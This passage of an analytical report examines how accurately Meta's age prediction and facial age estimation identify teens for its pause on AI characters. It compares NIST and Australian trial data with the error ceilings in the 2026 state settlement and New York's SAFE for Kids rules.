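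A teen who turns 18 next week and one who has just turned 13 count equally in the miss rate. Separate rates for younger and older teens show which group the software misses more often, and the 2026 settlement sets separate limits for the two groups.

Companies that sell age estimation often report how many years their estimates are off on average. This average does not show how often a program mistakes minors for adults or adults for minors. A program that always guesses a year and a half too high and one that always guesses a year and a half too low both have an average error of 1.5 years. The first lets through everyone aged 16 and a half or older, while the second catches everyone under 18 but also restricts adults younger than 19 and a half.

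Real algorithms also differ in this way, though less neatly. In the NIST results, one algorithm from Incode and one from Ondato were both off by an average of 3.1 years for people aged 18 to 24. But Incode's estimated that 5.3% of 17-year-olds were 25 or older, compared with 10.8% for Ondato's. Hanaoka and colleagues conclude that the average error is not an appropriate measure for age verification, because it doesn't show how many estimates are far too high. These results date from August 2025, and newer algorithms have lower error rates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

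An algorithm can have a small average error and still place many people in the wrong age range. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reported that a 2024 algorithm was off by an average of 1.88 years for 13- to 16-year-olds, the lowest error in that test. But it correctly placed just 57% of them in that age range (its true positive rate). The range is only four years wide, so an error of less than two years is often enough to put someone outside it. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (2026), a review of research on age checks, distinguishes an estimate of someone's age from a finding that they are over a limit.

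### The teens a test may leave out

A miss rate describes only the teens it was measured on. To enforce the pause, the software must find teens who gave an adult birthday, and they may be harder to recognise than teens in general. This selection problem can make a system look much better than it is.

Suppose that out of 100 teens, 80 gave their real birthday and 20 gave an adult one, roughly as in the British survey. The company restricts the 80 honest teens without any inference, and its software catches half of the other 20. The company could truthfully report that it misses 10% of teens, but the miss rate among the 20 teens the software was supposed to find is 50%. In the worked example, a 50% miss rate would leave 10,000 teens with access to the AI characters, compared with 2,000 at a 10% miss rate.

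Leaving honest teens out of the calculation solves only part of the problem. If a company tests its software on honest teens with their birthdays hidden, the accounts still belong to people who weren't trying to pass for adults. A teen who is trying to pass may leave her school out of her bio, delete birthday messages or keep her classmates off the account.

But some teens with adult birthdays may be easy to find. Those who joined too young, using a false birthday, may not know that Meta's records now list them as 18. They have no reason to hide their age, and their accounts are probably as easy to recognise as those of teens who gave their real birthday. The selection problem is worst if most teens with adult birthdays entered them on purpose, and the British survey doesn't report how many did.

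The minors' ages also matter, because 17-year-olds are harder to tell from adults than 13-year-olds are. Hanaoka and colleagues weight their results by how likely minors of each age are to try to get past a check. Their illustrative model, which they call ad hoc, assumes that 60% of 17-year-olds would try but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds. But in the British figures for Instagram, false adult birthdays were about as common among 13- to 15-year-olds as among 16- and 17-year-olds. An old false birthday is not an attempt to beat a check today, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a test made up mainly of 17-year-olds could exaggerate the miss rate on Instagram.

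Teens may also change their behavior once they know about the software. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that age inference may encourage people to create many accounts and abandon each one before the software has enough data to judge it. A test on accounts several years old would miss this. The assessment also found no clear data on how well age inference works, and Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) expresses "serious doubts" about some of the systems in use.

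Meta could measure the right miss rate by drawing a random sample of accounts with adult birthdays, establishing the holders' ages by other means, and comparing those ages with the software's results. The sample would have to be large. If 2% of the accounts belong to teens, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about 200 teen accounts, and a measured miss rate of 10% could easily be off by four percentage points in either direction. Teens would also be the most likely to refuse to show an identity document, so leaving out everyone who refused would bring back the selection problem.

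Complaints can't replace such a test. Adults wrongly flagged as teens notice that the AI characters are gone and can appeal, so Meta learns about at least some of these mistakes. But teens the system fails to detect keep their access and have no reason to report it.

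## What tests and deployments show about accuracy

No published data show how many teens Meta's age prediction misses or how many adults it wrongly flags as teens. When Meta announced its expanded age checks in May 2026, eWeek noted that the company gave no rates for either error, no breakdown by demographic group and no accuracy figures near the ages of 13, 16 and 18. Outside testers have published many accuracy figures, but mostly for facial age estimation. Those figures are more relevant to the selfie check that can overturn Meta's initial prediction than to the prediction itself.

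### Meta's own figures

The numbers Meta does give are counts of accounts, such as the "millions more teens" that EconoTimes reported Meta expected to reach through November's expansion. Such a count rises when the software catches more teens, but also when it misflags more adults. In the worked example with a million accounts, Meta would flag 27,800 at a 1% misflag rate and 47,400 at a 3% rate. The second search would look far more successful in a press release, although both would catch the same 18,000 teens.

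Meta has also said, in a statement quoted by Ortutay, that combining visual analysis with text and activity can "significantly increase" the number of underage accounts it removes. The claim concerns Meta's separate search for children under 13, so a good result there would not show that age prediction works for 13- to 17-year-olds.

Meta probably has better figures internally, because it can calculate both error rates for the people in the evaluation dataset that Meta (2022) described.

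The New Mexico case put Meta's age checks before a judge. In May 2026, MLex reported expert testimony from Brian Levine, who directs the Cybersecurity Institute at Manning College. He said Meta should verify users' ages and strengthen the protections that stop adults from talking to children. These recommendations don't help estimate how often the current checks are wrong.

The 2026 settlement may produce real measurements of accuracy. According to Ortutay, it calls for regular outside audits of how well the age checks work, though an audit does not have to produce a published number. EFF reads the settlement as requiring a formal assessment of accuracy before Meta can rely on its own methods.

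### Australia's review of age inference

Before its ban on social media for under-16s took effect, the Australian government funded a large trial of age checks. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing company, ran the trial and published the results in August 2025. The first headline finding of the volume on age inference, *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E* (2025), is that inference is "viable and effective in a variety of use cases".

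This finding came from a desk review, which showed that nine providers could describe a sensible system. Evaluators interviewed the providers and read their privacy policies and other documents, but did not try the systems or check their accuracy with real or artificial data. Their first criterion was "Accuracy (as claimed)", so the high accuracy that the volume reports for several providers is the providers' own claim.

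The review is more useful on which kinds of evidence deserve trust. The evaluators sorted them roughly like this:

| Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|
| Match with the electoral roll, verified credit card | Strong |
| School attendance, military service | Moderate |
| Engagement with content, patterns of account activity | Weak, mostly for use in combination or as a first screen |

Most of the signals Meta is known to use belong in the bottom row. The evaluators treated general browsing behaviour and app preferences with caution unless a provider had other supporting evidence, and they rated an inference from preteen slang as "low confidence". At least one provider had rejected social media followers as too unreliable a signal. This objection is weaker for Meta, which can look at followers' ages and activity instead of just their number.

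Some of Meta's signals are better than this. "Year 9" in a bio is close to a school record as evidence of age, provided that it describes the account holder. A company has to confirm that a fact it finds belongs to the right person, which the Age Check Certification Scheme calls "binding". The youth football coach mentioned earlier is a binding problem because his captions contain good evidence of his players' ages rather than his own.

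The strong evidence in the table is also better suited to confirming adults than to finding teenagers, which is Meta's purpose. A match with the electoral roll shows that somebody is an adult, but teenagers aren't the only people without a match. To find teens, Meta has to recognise signs of youth. The evaluators thought it difficult to sort young people into age groups by inference, because they have a small digital footprint so far. They were thinking of records and transactions, however, and a 14-year-old who has never held a bank card may still have two years of activity on Instagram.

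The finding most relevant to the pause concerns Verifymy, a company that inferred ages from email domains, registration data and login patterns. Its method identified schoolchildren well, but results for people aged 16 to 19 often clustered near 18. Websites using the service typically discarded those borderline results and asked for a facial age estimate. The evaluators gave no percentages and presumably relied on Verifymy's account, though a company selling age inference has little reason to invent a weakness at the age its customers care about.

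Other companies in the review set aside any inferred age between 17.5 and 18.5. The providers generally used weak inferences to trigger another check rather than to decide access. Meta changes the account first and lets the user object afterwards. This may be just as careful if Meta acts only on very confident estimates, but it has not published its cut-off.

### Facial estimates of Australian teenagers

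The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) reports about 28,000 tests that the trial's evaluators ran on facial age estimation software from 13 vendors. Most of the people tested were school students, and the rest were mystery shoppers, who tried the systems as ordinary customers would.

These results matter for the pause because an adult flagged by mistake may be able to get the settings changed back with a selfie, and a correctly flagged teen can try the same thing. If the selfie software takes the teen for an adult, she can get adult settings back even though Meta had flagged her correctly.

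The table shows how often software from six providers judged people to be 16 or over, with no safety margin:

| True age | Judged 16 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |
| 19 | 94% |
| 20 | 96% |
| 21 and over | 99% |

The software passed most 14-year-olds as 16, overestimating their ages by more than a year. It did no better with a limit of 13, where seven providers' software let through 63% of 12-year-olds and 45% of 10-year-olds, and wrongly turned away 24% of 13-year-olds.

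These figures have several weaknesses. The evaluators left two providers out of the table for the 16 limit because they performed so badly, so the table makes the systems tested look more accurate as a group than they were. Only 374 tests, spread over six providers, involved 15-year-olds, and the number of 15-year-olds was even smaller if the same students tried several systems. The volume's text also gives different error rates from its table. In the text, the software wrongly rejected 8.5% of 16-year-olds and 2.6% of 17-year-olds, but in the table the rates are 13.9% and 8.7%. The figures in the text are close to the table's figures for people a year older, so somebody probably read the wrong column.

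The evaluators recommend against using the software without a safety margin, which works like the challenge ages in NIST's tests. They estimate that with an age limit of 18, the software would very rarely accept minors if it required an estimated age of 21 or 22.

The chapter on performance covers the age limits of 13 and 16. For 18, the volume's headline figure is that most systems had a true positive rate of at least 92% when the estimated age was 19 or more. True positives here are adults whom the software accepts, so this rate does not show how many 17-year-olds got through. If the pattern at 16 also holds at 18, a 17-year-old would usually pass a selfie check with no margin.

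Meta and Snap gave the evaluators documents and interviews about their own use of facial age estimation. The resulting volume describes Meta's check but does not include its error rate. It also reproduces Yoti's own published figures, in which the average error across all ages fell from 3.22 years in 2019 to 2.4 years in 2025. Those figures do not include a separate average for 17-year-olds.

### NIST's results near 18

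NIST has tested far more faces than the Australian evaluators did, and it publishes results for each algorithm. Biometric Update reported that in NIST's update of 15 May 2026, the German company Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25, at 1.7%, plus or minus 1.0 percentage points. A false positive here is a minor whose estimated age is high enough to pass. Dermalog's rate can't be ranked against the weighted shares of minors given earlier for Yoti and Incode, because they are different measures.

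NIST's photos are not selfies. Hanaoka and colleagues used pictures from visa applications, police stations, immigration offices and border crossings, about eleven million of them in the first edition. The border photos come from a webcam that an officer operates, and often have poor lighting or a head turned to one side. This makes them a fair stand-in for a selfie taken in a bedroom. The table gives the average error in years for people aged 18 to 24, from the August 2025 edition:

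| Algorithm | Immigration office | Border webcam | Visa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Innovatrics (newer) | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Incode (newer) | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Jumio | 3.4 | 5.6 | 4.3 |

Jumio's error was about two-thirds larger on border photos than on office photos, while Innovatrics' error barely changed. Jumio's software also could not produce any estimate for 4.3% of the border photos. A company that chose its software by the office photos alone could find it less accurate than expected on selfies.

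NIST's tests also leave out most of what a determined teenager would do. Hanaoka and colleagues did not measure the effect of makeup, disguises or repeated attempts. Suppose a 17-year-old has a 1.6% chance of passing each time she takes a selfie. If the attempts were independent, she would have a 7.7% chance of passing at least once in five tries. They are not independent, because her face is the same each time, so the true figure is somewhere between 1.6% and 7.7%. A company can limit the number of attempts, which may help more than slightly better software.

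Based on NIST's figures for Yoti, fairly few of the teens in the earlier worked example would be missed. If all 18,000 teens whom Meta had caught took one selfie each, about 290 would pass at a challenge age of 25 and about 860 at a challenge age of 22.

The results are much less reassuring for young adults. In the same example, three-quarters of the misflagged adults were 18 or 19. A selfie check with a challenge age of 25 would turn nearly all of them away even if it estimated their ages perfectly, so they would probably have to show a document. The selfie check works well for 40-year-olds, but they are unlikely to be misflagged in the first place.

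### Differences between groups

Hanaoka and colleagues found that accuracy depends strongly on sex, region of birth, image quality and age, and that no algorithm is best for everybody. In the 2026 results, an algorithm from Onfido, which belongs to the security company Entrust, had a false negative rate of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men, according to Biometric Update. It was about twice as likely to turn away a man who was old enough as a woman who was. Both figures were among the lowest that NIST had recorded.

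If the software turns away fewer women than men because it gives female users higher age estimates than male users of the same age, it will also let through more underage girls than boys. A company that looked only at complaints from adults would miss this and conclude that the software treated women better.

The Australian evaluators compared errors across skin tones and judged the differences acceptable. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by its reaction to sunlight. The average error was 2.55 years for the two lightest types, 2.60 for the middle two and 3.01 for the two darkest. The evaluators divided each figure by the average of the three, which gave a ratio of 1.11 for the darkest group. They accepted any ratio from 0.80 to 1.25, following a rule of thumb that American regulators use to spot discrimination.

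This test is lenient, since the darkest group passed with an error 18% larger than the lightest group's. The benchmark average also gave the darkest group a third of the weight, although only about a tenth of the tests came from it, so the group's large errors made the benchmark easier to meet. Weighting by the number of tests raises the ratio of the group's error to the average to about 1.15, which would still have passed. More importantly, comparing average errors can't show whether a group has more missed teens or more misflagged adults.

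*The Guardian* analysed the trial's data and found the software less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. Young people in these groups were more likely to pass as over the limit, and older people were more likely to fail.

Both findings can be true, because skin tone is not the same as ancestry. People with a south-east Asian background may fall into several Fitzpatrick types, so averages for each type could hide their higher error rate. But the Guardian's reading seems safer, because the Age Check Certification Scheme weakens its own conclusion elsewhere in the volume. It reports more false positives for people with darker skin, and lower accuracy near the age limits for women and for people who are not white. It also admits that it tested too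 few First Nations people to judge.

By the May 2026 update, Innovatrics had reduced its average error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years, the point at which NIST starts to mark a result in yellow.

The Australian evaluators set out to compare results by age, sex, ethnicity and skin tone, but not by disability or language. Language makes no difference to a photo, but it could make a large difference to age inference, since a model trained to recognise "Year 9" may not recognise how pupils in Manila describe their school year. Meta has said it needs labelled examples in each language, which suggests that its miss rate varies between countries.

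The facial results can't predict which groups Meta's inference would treat worse, because skin tone does not affect when people log in or whom they follow. Meta's inference may well have its own biases. The evaluators warned that new migrants and remote First Nations communities may leave fewer of the records that inference relies on. Instagram could similarly misjudge a 20-year-old who is still finishing school, or an adult with a learning disability whose friends and interests resemble a teenager's. Better software would not necessarily help, because their accounts do look young.

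### ChatGPT, YouTube and Roblox

ChatGPT's age prediction is the closest parallel to Meta's system. OpenAI began rolling it out on consumer plans on 20 January 2026, three days before Meta announced the pause. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), users who say they are under 18 automatically get extra safeguards, and the prediction is meant to find minors who don't say so.

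The Decoder reported that ChatGPT's age-prediction model uses the times when people use ChatGPT, how long they have had the account and what age they gave at sign-up. If it classifies a user as a minor, ChatGPT blocks sexual roleplay and graphic violence, among other things. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says predictions can change, so an account that has had the adult version for months may move to the teen version. The user then gets an email and a request to verify their age through the company Persona.

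All of this is OpenAI's description of its own product. It shows that a company can run age inference on a very large service and let users appeal the result, as Meta's experience already suggested, but not how many 16-year-olds are using the adult version of ChatGPT.

OpenAI will learn about some of its misflagged adults through appeals, but a low number of appeals would be hard to interpret because an adult who only wants help with a spreadsheet may not bother to appeal. Meta's appeals might be a better guide to how many adults are misflagged, since someone who has lost a character they talked to every evening has more reason to appeal.

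YouTube began estimating viewers' ages in the United States in August 2025, using evidence such as what they watch and how old the account is. Like Meta, it infers age from a long record of activity. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, instead requires a video selfie before any user can chat, as Ortutay describes. The tests of facial estimation are therefore a better guide to Roblox than to YouTube. Meta asks for a selfie only after its software flags a user as a possible teen or the user tries to change a birthday, so a teen whom the software misses may never be asked for one.

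### How much of this applies to Meta

Meta has more data about its users than most of the companies in these examples. An Instagram account can show who someone's friends are, what those friends wrote on their birthday and which school's football team they follow, while Verifymy had an email address and some login data. If Verifymy could identify schoolchildren from that, Meta should be able to do so at least as well for younger teens with established accounts. Meta mostly loses this advantage with new accounts.

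Adding more signals will help less with 17-year-olds. In the Australian results, age inference and facial age estimation both made errors near the age limit, even though they used entirely different evidence, and Meta's errors are probably concentrated there too.

The test subjects also had little to gain by looking older, unlike a teen who wants an AI character back. The Australian students were taking part in a test at school, and NIST's subjects were being photographed for a visa or after an arrest. ChatGPT is an intermediate case, because OpenAI had announced that adults would get some previously restricted content, which gives minors there a reason to pass as adults too. The published error rates for minors are therefore more likely to be too low for Meta's situation than too high.

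None of these error rates would include teens who borrow a parent's account. eWeek cites a finding by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, that 54% of the 8- to 12-year-olds who used social media did so through a parent's or carer's account. The share is presumably lower among teenagers, who are old enough for their own accounts, but the pause gives them a new reason to borrow a parent's.

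## The error limits that Meta has accepted and regulators demand

In August 2026, as part of its settlement with 51 attorneys general, Meta accepted numerical limits on the share of teens it may mistake for adults. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the settlement as a consent judgment, so a federal court can enforce it. Section II.A, on age assurance, sets these limits but does not cap the share of adults Meta may mistake for teens. The settlement does not appear to regulate AI characters.

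### The ceilings on missed teens

The settlement's name for the miss rate is the "U18 false positive rate". According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*, this is the share of actual users aged 13 to 17 whom Meta wrongly identifies or predicts to be 18 or older, leaving out cases in which someone circumvented the method. The ceilings depend on the teen's age and on who developed the method. EFF's *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Is a Bad Deal for Teens* (2026) reproduces the text, which sets these limits:

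| Type of method | Deadline | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Within one year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own | Within one year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own | Within two years | 5% | 10% |

The deadlines are counted from the agreement's effective date. If that is 26 August 2026, the day the judge entered the judgment, Meta must meet the first error limits from late August 2027 and the tighter limits for its own methods a year later. As of December 2026, Meta does not yet have to meet any of them.

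The age prediction behind the pause is probably one of Meta's own methods, while Yoti's selfie check is a commercial one. Meta can't get the looser limits by copying a product already on sale, because the agreement treats an in-house method as commercial if its technology and methodology are functionally identical to those of a commercial one. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gives facial age estimation as an example of a commercially available technology. A commercial equivalent would be harder to find for a model built on Instagram's records of who follows whom.

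Facial age estimation looks able to meet the commercial ceilings. In NIST's tests, Yoti's algorithm passed 4.8% of minors at a challenge age of 22, even though 17-year-olds had the most weight in that figure. Results on real selfies could be worse, but Meta could raise the challenge age. Nobody outside Meta can say whether its age prediction can meet the ceilings too. The looser first-year limits suggest that Meta wanted time to improve it.

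The text applies the ceilings to "any" method that Meta deploys, so they limit the errors of each method but not the combined errors when Meta uses two in a row. Suppose its age prediction misses 10 out of 100 users aged 16 and 17, and the other 90 all take a selfie to get adult settings back. If the selfie check passes 10% of them, another 9 teens get adult settings. Each method has met its 10% ceiling, but Meta now treats 19 of the 100 teens as adults. Few groups of teens would all try the selfie check, so the real total would be lower.

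### Who checks the numbers

An accredited third party must test every method once a year. If Meta runs a commercial method with the settings used in the test and does not interfere with it, a certificate from such a tester also means that Meta is presumed to comply with the accuracy terms. The states would then have to show that something was wrong. Meta's own methods get no such presumption, and Meta must oversee them continuously to make sure they work as intended.

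An independent auditor oversees the whole settlement. Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices jointly choose the auditor. Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* reports that the auditor can see raw data and internal documents and take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding.

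This gives the states much more information about Meta's errors than the public has had, though not for all ten years of the settlement's obligations. According to ComplexDiscovery, the auditor starts two months after the effective date and leaves 120 days after the fifth final report. If those reports are annual, Meta will have no independent auditor for roughly the second half of the period, though the annual tests will continue.

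The public may see some of the results through other lawsuits. The settlement does not cover claims by individuals or school districts, and ComplexDiscovery notes that those plaintiffs could ask a court for the test data and certifications that Meta produces for the auditor. Meta could object that the material is confidential or irrelevant.

Meta must develop a model to detect children under 13 and, after the first year, set annual targets for acting against their accounts. Each year it must also certify how many of these accounts it has acted against, and the auditor must check how Meta arrived at the number. Like Meta's other account totals, this number goes up when Meta makes more mistakes. For 13- to 17-year-olds, the agreement relies on error rates, which are the better measure if the tester chooses the right teens.

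Other companies may end up with the same limits. About $5.3 billion of Meta's payment depends on conditions involving Snap, TikTok and YouTube, including that they take on binding age assurance obligations for 13- to 17-year-olds at least as strict as those in Section II.A. The settling states therefore have a financial reason to press these companies for similar terms.

### Accounts that Meta has not assessed

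Meta has one year to apply an age assurance method to every Instagram and Facebook user in the settling states. Many existing users may not notice. EFF suggests, for instance, that Meta could class someone as an adult because their Facebook account is more than 18 years old. EFF also thinks Meta will probably treat existing users who refuse an assessment as teens if it can't establish from its own data that they are adults.

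New users start with default protections. If Meta has not assessed a new user's age after 14 days, it must treat that user as a teen, unless the user says they are 18 or older. EFF says these self-declared adults are also treated as teens by default, but the clause it quotes gives them a separately defined set of protections.

This partly solves the problem of new accounts, because Meta has to restrict some things until it has checked the user's age. Meta could restrict AI characters in the same way, so that a 14-year-old who gave a false birthday could not start a chat on her first day, but none of the default rules that EFF quotes requires that.

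The delay may also affect the miss rate. The settlement's definition of a miss does not clearly cover a teen Meta hasn't assessed, because Meta has not yet identified or predicted that she is an adult. The longer Meta takes to assess new accounts, the more teens could be using Instagram without being counted as either misses or correct identifications.

### Teens who trick the method

A 15-year-old who gets her older sister to take the selfie for her has circumvented the method, so she does not count towards the ceiling. There is a reasonable case for measuring such tricks separately, since a vendor can then see whether its software guesses badly or is easy to fool. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Rules* (2026), a guide to implementing age assurance laws, defines accuracy as the correctness of age decisions when nobody tries to cheat, and treats resistance to cheating as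 a separate property.

The settlement requires Meta to discourage circumvention, including by limiting repeated attempts, but the terms that EFF quotes don't set a minimum rate at which Meta must detect it. A method could therefore meet every error limit and still be easy for a determined teenager to get around.

Circumvention of age prediction is also hard to define. Using someone else's face to pass an age check is clearly a trick, but a teen who deletes birthday messages from her profile may be trying to fool Meta's software or may just not want them there. If Meta misses her, she would count toward the miss rate unless circumvention is defined broadly enough to include what she did.

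Circumvention, in the broadest reading, would include entering a false birthday, so the ceilings would leave out nearly every teen whom age prediction is supposed to find. This reading seems unlikely, because users give their birthday before Meta applies any method, and the agreement distinguishes a user's stated age from the result of an age check.

### No ceiling on misflagged adults

EFF points out that the settlement does not limit how often Meta may mistake adults for teens. It only gives those adults a right to appeal. In principle, Meta could meet every ceiling by treating all its users as teens, because it would then miss no teens.

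Meta won't do that, because restricted adults would use its apps less, but this restraint is commercial rather than legal. If tests in 2027 showed a miss rate of 16% among 16- and 17-year-olds, Meta could get it below 14% by building a better model or by lowering the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off is quicker and has no development cost, and the settlement doesn't limit how many adults lose access to features as a result.

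Many of them would be 18 or 19, for the reasons given earlier. The ceilings for 16- and 17-year-olds are looser than those for younger teens, which reduces but does not remove the pressure to restrict young adults. The 10% limit in the second year increases that pressure again.

### Which teens are in the denominator

The settlement's miss rate is measured across all users who are actually 13 to 17, including those who gave Meta their real birthday. It may therefore have the selection problem described earlier, in which honest teens count as successes and make the rate lower than it would be for the others alone.

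Take 100 teens aged 13 to 15, of whom 80 gave a real birthday and 20 an adult one. Suppose Meta misses 7 of them, all among the 20. Its miss rate is 7%, exactly at the first-year ceiling for its own methods, but it has missed 35% of the teens with adult birthdays. With the same mix of teens, the settlement's ceilings translate like this:

| Miss rate among all teens | Miss rate among teens with adult birthdays |
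|---|---|
| 3% | 15% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 7% | 35% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 14% | 70% |

The one in five in this illustration comes from British survey data, not from the settling states. A lower share makes the result more extreme. In Ofcom's survey, 17% of the 16- and 17-year-olds with an Instagram profile had an adult age on it. If American teens were similar, Meta would have a miss rate of 17% without using age prediction. It would need to catch only 3 of every 17 teens with an adult age on their profile to meet the first-year ceiling of 14%.

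In the earlier example of a million accounts, 2,000 of the 20,000 teens who gave adult birthdays kept the AI characters. If those 20,000 are a fifth of all teens, there are 100,000 teens, and a 7% miss rate among all of them would let 7,000 keep the characters.

A tester could instead hide the stated birthdays and have the software estimate every teen's age from other evidence. The honest teens would no longer be automatic successes, so a 7% error rate overall could mean a rate close to 7% among teens who gave adult birthdays, or a higher one if those teens are harder to recognise.

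The wording gives some support to both approaches. The ceilings apply to methods, which suggests testing each method by itself. The definition counts teens whom Meta wrongly identifies, which suggests testing the final decision, with the birthday included.

The testing rules, as EFF and ComplexDiscovery describe them, specify who must test and how often, but not whether the test sample has to consist of teens who gave adult birthdays. Meta must use a commercial product with the settings that were tested, but that rule doesn't require the people in the test to resemble Meta's users. The answer may depend on the tester's protocol, so the protocol will be worth as much attention as the result.

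### Whether the settlement covers AI characters

The settlement's age assurance terms apply to Instagram and Facebook in places whose attorneys general signed. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, lists 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. Florida, New Mexico and Texas did not join. Texas has its own deal with Meta, which includes stricter age assurance, but ComplexDiscovery found no published text of the deal at the end of August.

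The pause reaches much further than the settlement, because it applies worldwide and people also talk to AI characters on WhatsApp, which the settlement does not cover. A missed teen in London or Miami does not count towards the ceilings, nor does one who uses a character on WhatsApp in Ohio.

The settlement does not seem to restrict AI characters, even on Instagram in the states that settled. The rest of Section II limits when teens can use the apps, which features they have and what content they see. EFF describes these restrictions in detail and lists none on AI characters, and the California Attorney General's office does not mention chatbots among the main terms. This fits the complaint by New Mexico's attorney general that the settlement left out a ban on romantic chatbot conversations with children. The overnight block also exempts messaging, and users chat with characters in the message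 inbox.

A lawyer could argue that the content terms cover some characters, since they require Meta to keep sexually explicit language and other unsuitable material away from teens. The definitions seem to be written for posts and accounts, though a character with a suggestive name or profile might qualify. Even then, Meta would only have to keep teens away from that character. These terms would still allow it to end the pause at any time and let teens talk to other characters.

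The error limits could still affect the pause indirectly. The agreement's deletion rule covers age-check data but not the outcome, such as a classification as "teen or adult", so Meta can keep that classification and use it to decide who may open a chat with a character. If it does, a lower miss rate under the settlement would also mean that the pause misses fewer teens, at least on Instagram and Facebook in the settling states. But Meta could also use a separate cut-off for the characters, and the audited miss rate would then not apply to the pause.

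### New York's limits by age

New York, one of the settling states, also has its own limits under the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, a 2024 law on social media feeds. The state's attorney general released the final rules on 28 July 2026. They take effect on 25 January 2027, about seven months before the settlement's first ceilings are likely to apply.

ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) explains that the rules restrict personalised feeds, as well as notifications sent between midnight and 6 a.m. They do not cover AI characters. A platform may show a personalised feed only to a user it has found to be an adult, or to a minor whose parent has consented. Under Meta's pause, by contrast, a user with an adult birthday keeps the characters until Meta suspects that the user is a teen.

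Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* gives the highest share of minors at each age whom a method may take for adults. The table sets them beside the settlement's final ceilings:

| Age | New York | Settlement, Meta's own methods | Settlement, commercial methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| 14 and 15 | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| 16 | 8% | 10% | 10% |
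| 17 | 15% | 10% | 10% |

New York also sets limits of 0.1% for children up to age 7 and 1% for those aged 8 to 12. The figures in the table can't be ranked directly, but New York's rules look stricter for everyone under 17 and looser for 17-year-olds, which may be roughly right.

Neither standard is always stricter for 16- and 17-year-olds, because the settlement combines ages that New York separates. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of 16- and 17-year-olds. A method that misses 3% of the 16-year-olds and 17% of the 17-year-olds has a combined rate of 10%, which meets the settlement's ceiling but exceeds New York's limit for 17-year-olds. A method that misses 8% and 14% meets New York's limits, but its combined rate of 11% exceeds the settlement's ceiling.

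The two sets of limits also exclude different cases. New York's basic limits exclude users who refuse to provide data and checks that end without a clear answer. A method could meet these limits by giving no answer in difficult cases, so New York adds a "total accuracy minimum", which applies the same percentages with inconclusive results included. The settlement's ceilings exclude circumvention, which New York's definition does not expressly exclude. ComplexDiscovery warns against ranking the two sets of numbers for this reason.

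New York requires a method to detect at least 98% of attempts to get around it, so it can miss only one in 50. The settlement seems to have no such figure. How meaningful the requirement is depends on which tricks the tester tries, since a method may be excellent at spotting a photo held up to the camera but useless against a borrowed account.

Meta could probably submit its age prediction for certification in New York. The rules allow age inference, and ZwillGen cites existing activity on a platform as an example of the information a method might use. An accredited third party must certify each method every year, and the platform must keep the results for at least ten years.

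New York requires certification to include the rate at which a method mistakes adults for minors, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. The published accounts give no maximum for this rate. The measured rates would be useful evidence about misflagged adults if they ever became public.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute noticed the lack of a maximum. Its *KGI Comments in Response to the New York SAFE for Kids Act* (2025) pointed to the high error rates of some methods and urged the state to balance accuracy better against availability, meaning eligible people's ability to get access. An adult whom a method wrongly rejects in New York can still use a chronological feed, so the error does less harm there than it would on a service that shut the adult out.

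The rules may also face a legal challenge. NetChoice, an industry group, says in *New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* that courts have already overturned similar laws in other states. Meta may therefore have to prepare for the January limits without knowing whether they will last.

### What New Mexico asked for and what the court ordered

In New Mexico's own case against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million, as PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* reports. Judge Biedscheid then found that Instagram and Facebook were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably harms the public. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment.

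New Mexico had also asked the judge to order age verification. Meta said in a court filing that it would have to withdraw its services from the state if he did, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta's Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). The attorney general, Raúl Torrez, replied that Meta had the technology to comply and was refusing to put children's safety first.

Accounts of the case also mention a demand for 99% accuracy, but this figure may not have been about age checks. At least one press account links it to detecting images of child sexual abuse.

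A 99% requirement for age checks could be very strict or nearly meaningless, depending on what it measures. If a company had to catch 99% of minors, its miss rate could be no higher than 1%, far below the settlement's ceilings. If 99% of all its decisions had to be right, it could pass without flagging anyone, as long as teens held fewer than 1% of the accounts it checked. The software in the earlier example would fail that second test, because only 98.8% of its decisions were right.

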